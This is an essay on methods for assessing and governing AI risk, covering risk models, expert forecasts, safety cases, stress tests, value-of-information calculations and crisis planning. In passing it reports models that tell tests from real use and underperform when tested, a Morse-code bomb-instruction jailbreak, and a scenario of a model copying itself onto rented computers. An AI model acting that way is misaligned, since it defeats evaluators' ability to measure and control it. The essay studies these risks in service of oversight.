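*Probabilistic risk assessment* joins many such trees to estimate the risk from a whole system, such as a nuclear plant. Engineers can use a plant's blueprints to ask how each part might fail, but AI developers have no comparable blueprint because a model's internal workings come from training on data. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues instead have assessors examine different aspects of an AI system and sample the hazards each might create. The assessors then trace causal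 chains forward from the system and backward from possible harms, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook.

This makes it harder to overlook a whole class of dangers, but sampling can still miss the one that matters. The steps may depend on one another. A model that helps criminals get into a network may also help them avoid detection, so multiplying separate estimates for each step can underestimate the risk.

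AI can change several factors in a risk estimate at once. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $10 million a year. If AI lets them attempt 200 attacks and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $60 million a year.

Nobody knows factors like these exactly. Suppose each of the three factors in the $60 million estimate could be anywhere from half to twice the value used. If all three are at the low end, the damage is $7.5 million, and if all are at the high end, it is $480 million. When the errors are independent, some usually cancel out, so the likely range is narrower. Analysts often estimate that range by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and multiplies the values together.

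The table assumes that the errors are independent, that each factor has a 90 percent chance of being within the stated distance of its estimate, and that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given multiple.

| Possible error in each factor | Middle estimate | 90% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Twofold | $60 million | $18 million to $199 million | $78 million |
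| Tenfold | $60 million | $1.1 million to $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The average loss rises with uncertainty because doubling a loss of $60 million adds $60 million, while halving it removes only $30 million. With tenfold errors, the average is about 18 times the middle estimate, and the true loss has a nearly 90 percent chance of being below that average.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages are misleading when people multiply very uncertain probabilities. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. For decisions, though, the average is usually the right figure. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3.9 percent. People who planned for the most likely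 figure, 1 percent, would be preparing for about a quarter of the overall risk. The spread is still worth reporting because it shows how much new evidence could change the estimate.

### Estimates for cyberattacks and epidemics

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built chains like this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They started with figures for attackers without AI, then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests.

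Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. They used a form of the *Delphi method* in which each expert gave estimates and reasons separately, discussed them with the others, and then made final estimates alone. This scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each of them the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions.

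The best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the fall was partly an artifact, because they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

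Human and simulated experts both judged the attacks on small companies, and their estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed by more than tenfold. They mostly agreed about probabilities and disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers. The human experts also made some odd judgments. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate regardless of the AI's capability.

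Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, since criminals and victims publish little about failed attacks, and the success rate can't be known without counting the failures. The study is more useful for showing which factors experts disagree about.

Forecasters have even less evidence on biological attacks, which are much rarer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk that people would cause an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, these yearly risks compound to about 3 and 14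 percent.

The organization Active Site later ran a randomized trial of whether AI models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the risk of an outbreak would only double, possibly because an attacker also has to obtain materials and avoid getting caught.

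The trial shows that forecasters can learn from experiments. But it tested only their predictions about laboratory work, and nobody knows yet how accurate their forecasts of epidemics are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert judgment, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out, but nuclear experts can draw on decades of operating records.

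Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of its risks. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and by March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model won't enable untrained people to make a dangerous virus. It could cite evaluations to show that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, and tests by outsiders to show that its filters block access to the rest. An independent reviewer can then challenge each claim.

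This method can miss a danger even when every claim is true. In this example, the argument doesn't cover trained biologists, who may need much less help. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to find every scenario or estimate its probability, and the researchers want risk models to provide evidence for safety cases. They reviewed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet give such strong guarantees because they don't understand well enough how their models work.

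### Testing whole systems

Specialists in natural disasters divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, exposure is the number of people and buildings in the area, and vulnerability is how badly the shaking would harm them. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, applies this division to AI. A program that recommends videos may do little harm to any one viewer but still be a serious risk because so many people use it. A robot that cares for elderly people may be risky because its users are vulnerable.

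Testing one model covers only part of the risk. It leaves out the scale of use, which can turn a very rare error into a daily event, and interactions with other systems, where AI agents that behave well separately may spread one another's mistakes. It also won't show whether the people who work with the model are gradually losing the ability to work without it.

Stress tests like those central banks use could cover some of these gaps. Central banks made these tests a regular part of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. Officials describe a severe but believable scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and banks calculate their losses. Officials then check whether each bank would still have enough capital to keep operating. Some tests add a second round, in which struggling banks sell assets, prices fall further, and other banks lose money too. The tests show which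 banks would fail in the scenario and what they would need to survive, but they don't estimate how likely the scenario is.

A health regulator could do the same for AI. Suppose 60 of a region's 100 hospitals use one model to schedule operations, and the regulator asks what would happen if the model failed for three days. If those hospitals could do 80 percent of their normal work without it, the region would lose the capacity of 12 hospitals. The other 40 could make up the loss if each had 30 percent spare capacity.

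Suppose the regulator repeats the test five years later, after the 60 hospitals have cut the staff who used to do the scheduling. The hospitals can now do only half their normal work without the model, so if it failed, the region would lose the capacity of 30 hospitals and could replace only 12. The model may have become more reliable in the meantime, so tests of the model alone would suggest that the risk had fallen.

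Stress tests cover only the scenarios someone has thought of, and they depend on honest information from the institutions tested. Banks also adapt to them. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, compares financial regulation to whack-a-mole, because banks look for ways around each rule and the risk reappears elsewhere in another form. Hospitals could likewise prepare for a three-day failure that the regulator has announced and neglect a model that keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers. Regulators could make this harder by changing the scenario every year.

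### Whether to put a number on catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. Forecasters can use records of similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. They can calculate from a well-supported theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously among forecasters.

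Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among expert forecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on very small risks, because a habit of exaggerating such risks is practically impossible to detect. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the forecaster who always reports the true probability would get the better score.

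Larger exaggerations would be easier to detect if there were enough similar events. If forecasters gave each of 50 independent events a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be only about 0.5 percent if they were right, but about 60 percent if the true chance of each was 1 percent. The main problem with checking estimates of extinction risk this way is the lack of comparable events, since extinction can't happen repeatedly.

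Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters lean high because some scoring rules heavily penalize giving a very low probability to something that then happens. This is less of a bias than it seems, because the rule they discuss rewards forecasters for giving their honest overall probability. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent should answer with the average, 2.8 percent, which is higher than three of the four values for the same reason as in the cyberattack example. Their worry about who makes the forecasts is more convincing, since people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it and then spend much of their time with others who agree.

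Defenders of these forecasts reply that every policy implies some estimate of the risk. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model, full release had the highest expected value only if the chance of danger was below about 3 percent. A government that allows full release because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Forecasts too poor to justify restrictions are also too poor to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

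This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unknown probability as zero, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. Governments may not need an exact figure, though. Requiring developers to report accidents might be worthwhile whether the risk of extinction is 0.1 or 10 percent, while the justification for a long ban on advanced AI could depend on which figure is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case on such a ban, because a government that imposes large losses on people should be able to explain why it believes the number.

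Their argument is weaker for harms smaller than extinction. Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, and researchers can test some of the steps towards a biological attack. Estimates of these risks are therefore more trustworthy than estimates of extinction risk, but their exact figures are still unreliable.

### Alternatives to a single number

The simplest alternative to a single probability is a range, which is enough when every figure in it supports the same decision. But a range doesn't show whether someone has strong evidence on both sides or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes two measures instead. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

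Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the unseen sides and disappears once you have seen them.

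Two experts who both put the risk of extinction from AI at 25 percent could have very different amounts of evidence. One might have enough to fully settle the odds, so that belief and plausibility are both 25 percent. The other might have almost none, with a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent. A policymaker who heard only "25 percent" couldn't tell the two estimates apart, even though new research would probably change the second much more.

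Lohn's method shows how little is known about the risk, but not how to act on it. A range from 0.1 to 99.7 percent is compatible with either releasing or banning almost any model, so the decision depends on a further rule, such as a precautionary one. The result also depends on how much analysts trust each expert, which they may have little basis for judging.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle developed *potential surprise theory*, which replaces probabilities with ratings of how surprised people would be if each outcome happened. They rate an outcome zero if they see nothing to prevent it, and give it the highest rating if they think it impossible. Unlike probabilities, the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several conflicting outcomes can all be rated zero.

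Derbyshire thinks this makes the theory suitable for risks that nobody can list completely. Suppose an analyst gives three possible effects of a new AI system probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If a colleague then thinks of a fourth effect, the analyst has to lower those probabilities to make room for it. The analyst could have reserved some probability for unlisted effects, but nobody knows how much, and people tend to reserve too little. With potential surprise, the analyst can rate the fourth effect and leave the other ratings alone. Dominitz and Manski's method for incomplete lists has the same advantage, because its degrees of membership don't have to add to 1 either.

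Derbyshire uses the United Kingdom's response to COVID-19 in early 2020 as an example of what goes wrong with ordinary estimates. The government modeled the spread of the virus before it imposed a strict quarantine, but the models underestimated how fast cases would double. By one estimate, acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. The example supports caution about early estimates, but it doesn't show that probabilities were the problem. A model that included a realistic chance of faster spread would also have given the government reason to act sooner.

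Potential surprise is a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention. A regulator who would be equally unsurprised by 100 deaths and by a million can't calculate an expected loss from that, or check whether a safeguard has halved the risk. Surprise ratings are more useful for choosing scenarios for a stress test, because officials can look for outcomes that would do enormous harm and wouldn't be very surprising.

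## Whether building the capacity to assess risk should come first

Estimates of AI's dangers are so uncertain that a government might reasonably want better ones before it does anything else. It would need people who can find and measure risks, reliable methods, access to the models, and institutions to track the results. These take time to put in place, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious danger.

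The evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Some harms appear only when people use a system. In one study that the report describes, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Developers also keep much of what they know private, including the data they used and the safety problems they found. Outsiders can't build a copy of a leading model to study, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

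The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because some early measures produce the missing evidence.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that ignorance about AI's risks is a reason to regulate now, as long as the rules make developers produce information. It distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Having little evidence that an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but it also makes the labeling requirement more useful.

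Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and test systems. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, have outsiders assess them too, monitor how people use the models after release, and report serious incidents promptly. They would also document their security, computing power and any shutdown procedures. None of these goals depends on a particular danger being real, so people who disagree about the risk of extinction could support all of them.

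Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side win a lawsuit. Two further goals from Casper and colleagues would counter this incentive by protecting employees who report violations and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company that kept no proper records would then look worse in court than one that did.

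Developers may object that 15 sets of duties are a heavy burden, or that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding of these, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. The first reply is less convincing for a small company with no compliance staff, but the duties would mostly apply to systems above some threshold of cost or computing power. A badly placed threshold would usually just create some unnecessary paperwork.

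Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the climate skeptic Fred Singer wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both statements next to a 2024 letter against California's bill on the most advanced AI models and ask readers to guess which is which.

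Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but American regulation began only in 1966, with a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The report also says that ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

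These precedents support disclosure rules better than they support the claim that AI is dangerous. The tobacco and oil companies hid evidence they had. AI developers may be hiding some too, though Bommasani and colleagues explicitly don't accuse them of the same motives. But much of the evidence about AI's worst risks doesn't exist yet, so a duty to disclose can't reveal it.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to use evidence from simulations, deliberate attacks on a system and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as records of past harm. People could predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. Under the general approach that Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify", companies would publish what they know about their models, independent evaluators would check it under legal protection, and a reporting system would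 collect cases of harm after release.

They also argue that the chance to act may not last. The internet's early designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread by itself to 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but governments mostly dealt with incidents one at a time, and the flaws remained when the internet became a commercial network. This history is a good reason to start collecting evidence early, and to take other action before the evidence is complete.

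*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, likewise asks policymakers to set up systems for leading developers to report evidence. Such rules have broad support, partly because they leave the hardest decisions for later.

### Precaution as a wider inquiry

In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) argues that precaution should change how risks are assessed. He thinks it is a mistake to treat it only as what officials do once risk assessment has reached its limits, as the European Commission and many others do. In his view, precaution means taking the time to gather more relevant information and consider more options. The result may be a ban, but it may equally be labels, licenses, monitoring or compensation.

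Stirling lists 17 features of a good precautionary inquiry, starting with independence from vested interests. A lack of independence long kept attention away from the harm that asbestos did to workers. Assessors should compare a technology with its substitutes, which doctors failed to do when they overused diagnostic X-rays. They should check the claimed benefits as well as the risks. Regulators neglected to check the benefits when they licensed the drug DES for pregnant women. Assessors should use knowledge from outside the specialist field, such as birdwatchers' knowledge of fish stocks.

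Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system to schedule operations. A capability evaluation would measure how well the system schedules them. In an inquiry of Stirling's kind, assessors would also ask whether simpler software would be enough, whether the promised savings are real, what the nurses expect to go wrong, and whether the hospital could return to its old method. These questions take little effort to ask, and the answers might matter more than the test score.

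Stirling admits that a full inquiry takes much more time and money than a test. No regulator could carry one out for every new model. He suggests screening cases first. Familiar risks would go to ordinary risk assessment, disputes about values to a process that involves the people affected, and only cases with serious scientific uncertainty to a full inquiry. The screening would have to be quick, because a developer may replace a model within months.

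Stirling also argues that precaution steers innovation instead of stopping it, as when restraint on nuclear power gave an advantage to renewable energy. The argument fits choices between AI products well, since a hospital that rejects one system can buy another. It is less reassuring to someone who thinks high capability is itself the danger, because a rival model with the same capability would be no safer.

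### What a test is worth

Economists measure the *value of information* by how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone does a test first. In the earlier example, releasing a model to everyone is worth 100 if the model is benign and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Staging the release is worth 70 if the model is benign and −50 if it is dangerous, and withholding it is worth 0 either way. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the expected value is −10 for full release, 58 for staging and 0 for withholding, so without a test the developer should stage the release.

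A perfect test would let the developer release every benign model and withhold every dangerous one. The expected value would be 0.9 × 100, or 90, which is 32 more than without the test.

Now suppose the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of benign ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them along with 90 benign ones. The other 830 models pass, including 20 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. Full release is best when that chance is below about 3 percent, so the developer fully releases the models that pass. Of the flagged models, 47 percent are dangerous, which is low enough that staging is still better than withholding. The average value over all 1,000 models is 63.3, only 5.3 more than without a test.

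A test that catches half of the dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, does not change the decision. A model that passes has a 5.8 percent chance of being dangerous and a flagged model has a 36 percent chance, and staging is the best choice for both.

| Test | Best plan | Expected value | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stage | 58 | – |
| Catches 50%, 10% false alarms | Stage whatever the result | 58 | 0 |
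| Catches 80%, 10% false alarms | Release if it passes, stage if flagged | 63.3 | 5.3 |
| Perfect | Release if it passes, withhold if flagged | 90 | 32 |

With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a test has to catch about 74 percent of dangerous models to be useful here. This is a reason to spend money on improving a few important tests instead of running many weak ones, unless the weak ones fail in different ways and can be combined.

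The example also shows that the value of a test can depend heavily on how likely people thought the danger was beforehand. A perfect test is worth between about 31 and 42 for any chance of danger from 3 to 58 percent, so people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree that it would be valuable. The test that catches 80 percent is worth about 16 if the chance of danger is 5 percent, and almost nothing if it is 15 percent. The developer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of the danger, which it doesn't yet have, to know whether an imperfect test is worth running.

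### Restricting first

Some people think AI is too dangerous to wait for better tests. Kapoor and Narayanan describe and argue against one version of this view, held by the writer Derek Thompson, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Thompson thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect. He thinks this could justify extraordinary regulation that stops companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

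The weakness of current tests supports Thompson's view. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests can't yet rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. One system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. Tests also become less reliable if models can recognize them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models have become better at telling tests from real use. It also says that in experiments, some models have performed below their ability when tested.

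A test can be worse than no test if the developer overestimates how well it works. Suppose the developer believes its test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, but it catches only half. The developer releases every model that passes, including 50 dangerous ones out of the 1,000 tested, instead of the 20 it expected. The average value falls to 34.8, below the 58 from staging every release without a test.

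The example also shows that ignorance doesn't justify full release, because the best choice without a test is staged release, which is a restriction. "Assess first" is therefore bad advice if it means developers may release everything until the tests improve. It makes sense only if releases are limited in the meantime, and the dispute is then about how strict the limit should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan want that limit to be mild. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which governments can control, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access gains a few months at most. To gain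 more time, a government would need ever wider powers over what people may build and publish.

The value of a few months' delay depends on who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes estimating the delay separately for each group. Suppose that withholding a model that can find software flaws delays a criminal gang by three months and a foreign intelligence agency by none, while hospitals wait a year for a version they can use. The restriction then helps the attackers. If the developer gives hospitals and software companies early access, the same three months let them fix flaws before the gang can exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluation before release could help defenders in this way.

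The case for restricting first is much stronger when a mistake would be permanent. If a model might escape human control, defenders can't learn from the first failure, and a delay of even a few months could allow a decisive test. The case is weaker for dangers that other models already create, because a restriction then prevents little harm and may stop researchers from studying how people use the technology.

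### Building resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favor concentrating on *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They argue that governments can't reliably find AI's risks before people use it, so both risk analysis and precaution are poorly suited to it. They think society should prepare to limit the damage from failures it can't foresee.

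Computer security is the main example. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. People responded by paying for reports of security flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find more flaws than any unaided human could have been free to download for years, and defenders have often made better use of them than attackers because defenders know their own systems. There are similar opportunities to defend against biological attacks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

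Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. Three of them should help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- protecting institutions such as a free press;
- building technical knowledge and government expertise;
- preparing specific defenses, such as early warning systems.

The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having several competing regulators. These measures would spread power if AI remains an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend them, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course.

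Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience is also risk assessment. They want more research on how attackers use AI, transparency from developers, reports of harmful incidents, and policy evaluations that count new evidence as a benefit. Casper and colleagues ask for many of the same things. The two groups disagree mainly about forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction".

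However, Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of uncertainty gives a good reason to investigate the worst risks. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations settled the question. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, more observation probably won't settle much, because the outcome depends on choices that people haven't made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid, since research could show whether the assumptions behind the fear are true. If they are right, assessing this risk could be unusually valuable. Resilience also offers the least protection against it, because humanity can't recover from extinction.

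The economist Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody could have known about in advance. Howell's reason is that generative AI is complex and changeable, and people use it within complex societies. Because some harm is unavoidable while society learns, Howell recommends that governments write rules for particular uses and arrange for victims to get redress, perhaps through insurance.

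This is sensible for harms that money can repair. A bank can compensate a customer whose loan its AI system wrongly refused, and regulators would learn from the claims where the system fails. But insurers need a rough estimate of likely losses to set a price, so they also depend on incident reports and tests. A catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurers would leave most victims without compensation.

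There is also little evidence about which resilience measures work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation, and they are hard to design without knowing which risks are most likely. AI that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Funding is limited too. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting social systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone.

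Kapoor and Narayanan blame part of this neglect on politics. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. This explains why governments favor restrictions, but it also counts against relying on resilience, which will work poorly where government isn't competent.

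### Planning for many futures

Officials can also prepare for AI without agreeing on what is most likely to happen. In methods for decisions under deep uncertainty, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends one such method, *robust decision making*, in which analysts test each strategy against hundreds of possible futures and prefer strategies that do tolerably well in most of them. Officials also agree beforehand on *signposts*, developments that will trigger a change of plan, and on what the change will be. Dutch flood planners already work in a similar way.

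Governments tend to rank threats by likelihood and damage and prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach can miss AI. It reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The assessment therefore requires a likelihood estimate even for dangers that have no record. A high ranking doesn't guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza headed the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a virus that people spread without showing symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

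The UK assessment's likelihood cutoff may matter less than its two-year limit. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly five times the cutoff. But if most of the danger lies more than two years ahead, the assessment would still leave it out.

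Mengesha and colleagues begin with what a government would need to do in a crisis. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to notice, and some agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. They collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, chosen to be as different as possible, regardless of likelihood. For each government capability, they then asked whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

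Their pilot study covered 13 of 65 capabilities. All but one would need advance preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The order changed when the team counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright. Mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model already in use.

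The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and they don't hold strongly to the ranking. Still, their simplest advice, to decide now which agency would lead in each kind of crisis, requires few resources and no forecast.

Planners can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. If they give every scenario equal weight, their choice of scenarios determines how much weight each kind of risk gets. Mengesha and colleagues mention an American list of 15 planning scenarios. Twelve involved terrorism, so the resulting plans favored responses to it. Choosing scenarios that differ in stated ways makes such a bias easier to see, but planners still decide which differences to use.

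*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also recommends rules that would remain useful in several plausible futures. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* adds that officials need the resources to act early and to expand their response quickly. Both recommendations depend on someone watching for signs of change, so a government that can't measure what AI systems do can't follow an adaptive plan. Adapting also works only if the warning comes before the damage. If society can pass a tipping point without noticing, as in Guillouet and Martimort's model, no warning will come in time and some restraint has to come first.

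### When assessment deserves priority

Assessment should come first when the result could change a decision, will arrive in time, and comes from someone independent enough to be believed.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing a test around the decision it is meant to inform. Before testing whether a model can find software flaws, for instance, a developer would state which score leads to full release and which to a release limited to vetted users. Setting these scores in advance also makes a bad result harder to ignore, which matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may override accurate findings when they have other priorities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests a written release decision that gives the evidence for each estimate and states what would cause the decision to be reconsidered.

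Some precautions, such as a manual backup for a hospital's scheduling system, are worth having whatever the result of a test, so they don't need to wait for one. Testing also can't settle some disputes about a long ban on advanced AI, because they are about whether any benefit could justify a risk of extinction.

Whether to assess risk first depends on how fast the models change and how much people lose by waiting. In the release example, suppose waiting for a test result reduces the benefits of every benign model by the same percentage. The test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 6 percent, while a perfect test remains worthwhile up to a loss of about 36 percent. The developer could release the model in stages while the test runs, which would preserve much of the benefit but expose some people to harm if the model is dangerous.

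Developers can't test constantly, so they need a margin between the capability level that sets off an alarm and the level that is dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this margin a safety buffer and says developers measure it in computing power or months. If a capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, it grows more than threefold in six months. A developer that tests twice a year would have to set its alarm below a third of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up, developers need a larger buffer or more frequent tests.

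Even a perfect test is worth less if the tester isn't independent of the developer. Suppose a developer runs the test itself but reports half of its dangerous models as safe, and the regulator knows this happens. A model with a clean report then has a 5.3 percent chance of being dangerous, so the regulator allows only a staged release. This lowers the test's value from 32 to 2.5. An honest developer suffers too, because the regulator can't distinguish its reports from dishonest ones and limits its safe models to a staged release.

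Outside assessors can fix this only if they have real access. ExxonMobil's scientists were competent and had good data, but the public couldn't rely on the company to report what they found. An assessor with no access to a model could speak freely but would have little to report. When Casper and colleagues compared seven governments in February 2025, none fully required independent assessments of the most advanced systems. Government institutes may also have interests of their own, especially if their country is racing to build the same technology. It would be safer to give several assessors access, pay them from a source that no developer controls, and let them publish without the developer's permission, except for details that would help an attacker.

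## How precaution has been applied to AI so far

Companies and governments have already restricted AI models over unproven dangers. Only some of them called this precaution, so it is more useful to ask what harm they wanted to prevent, how much evidence they had, what remedy they chose, and whether they assessed the risk of one model or of a whole series.

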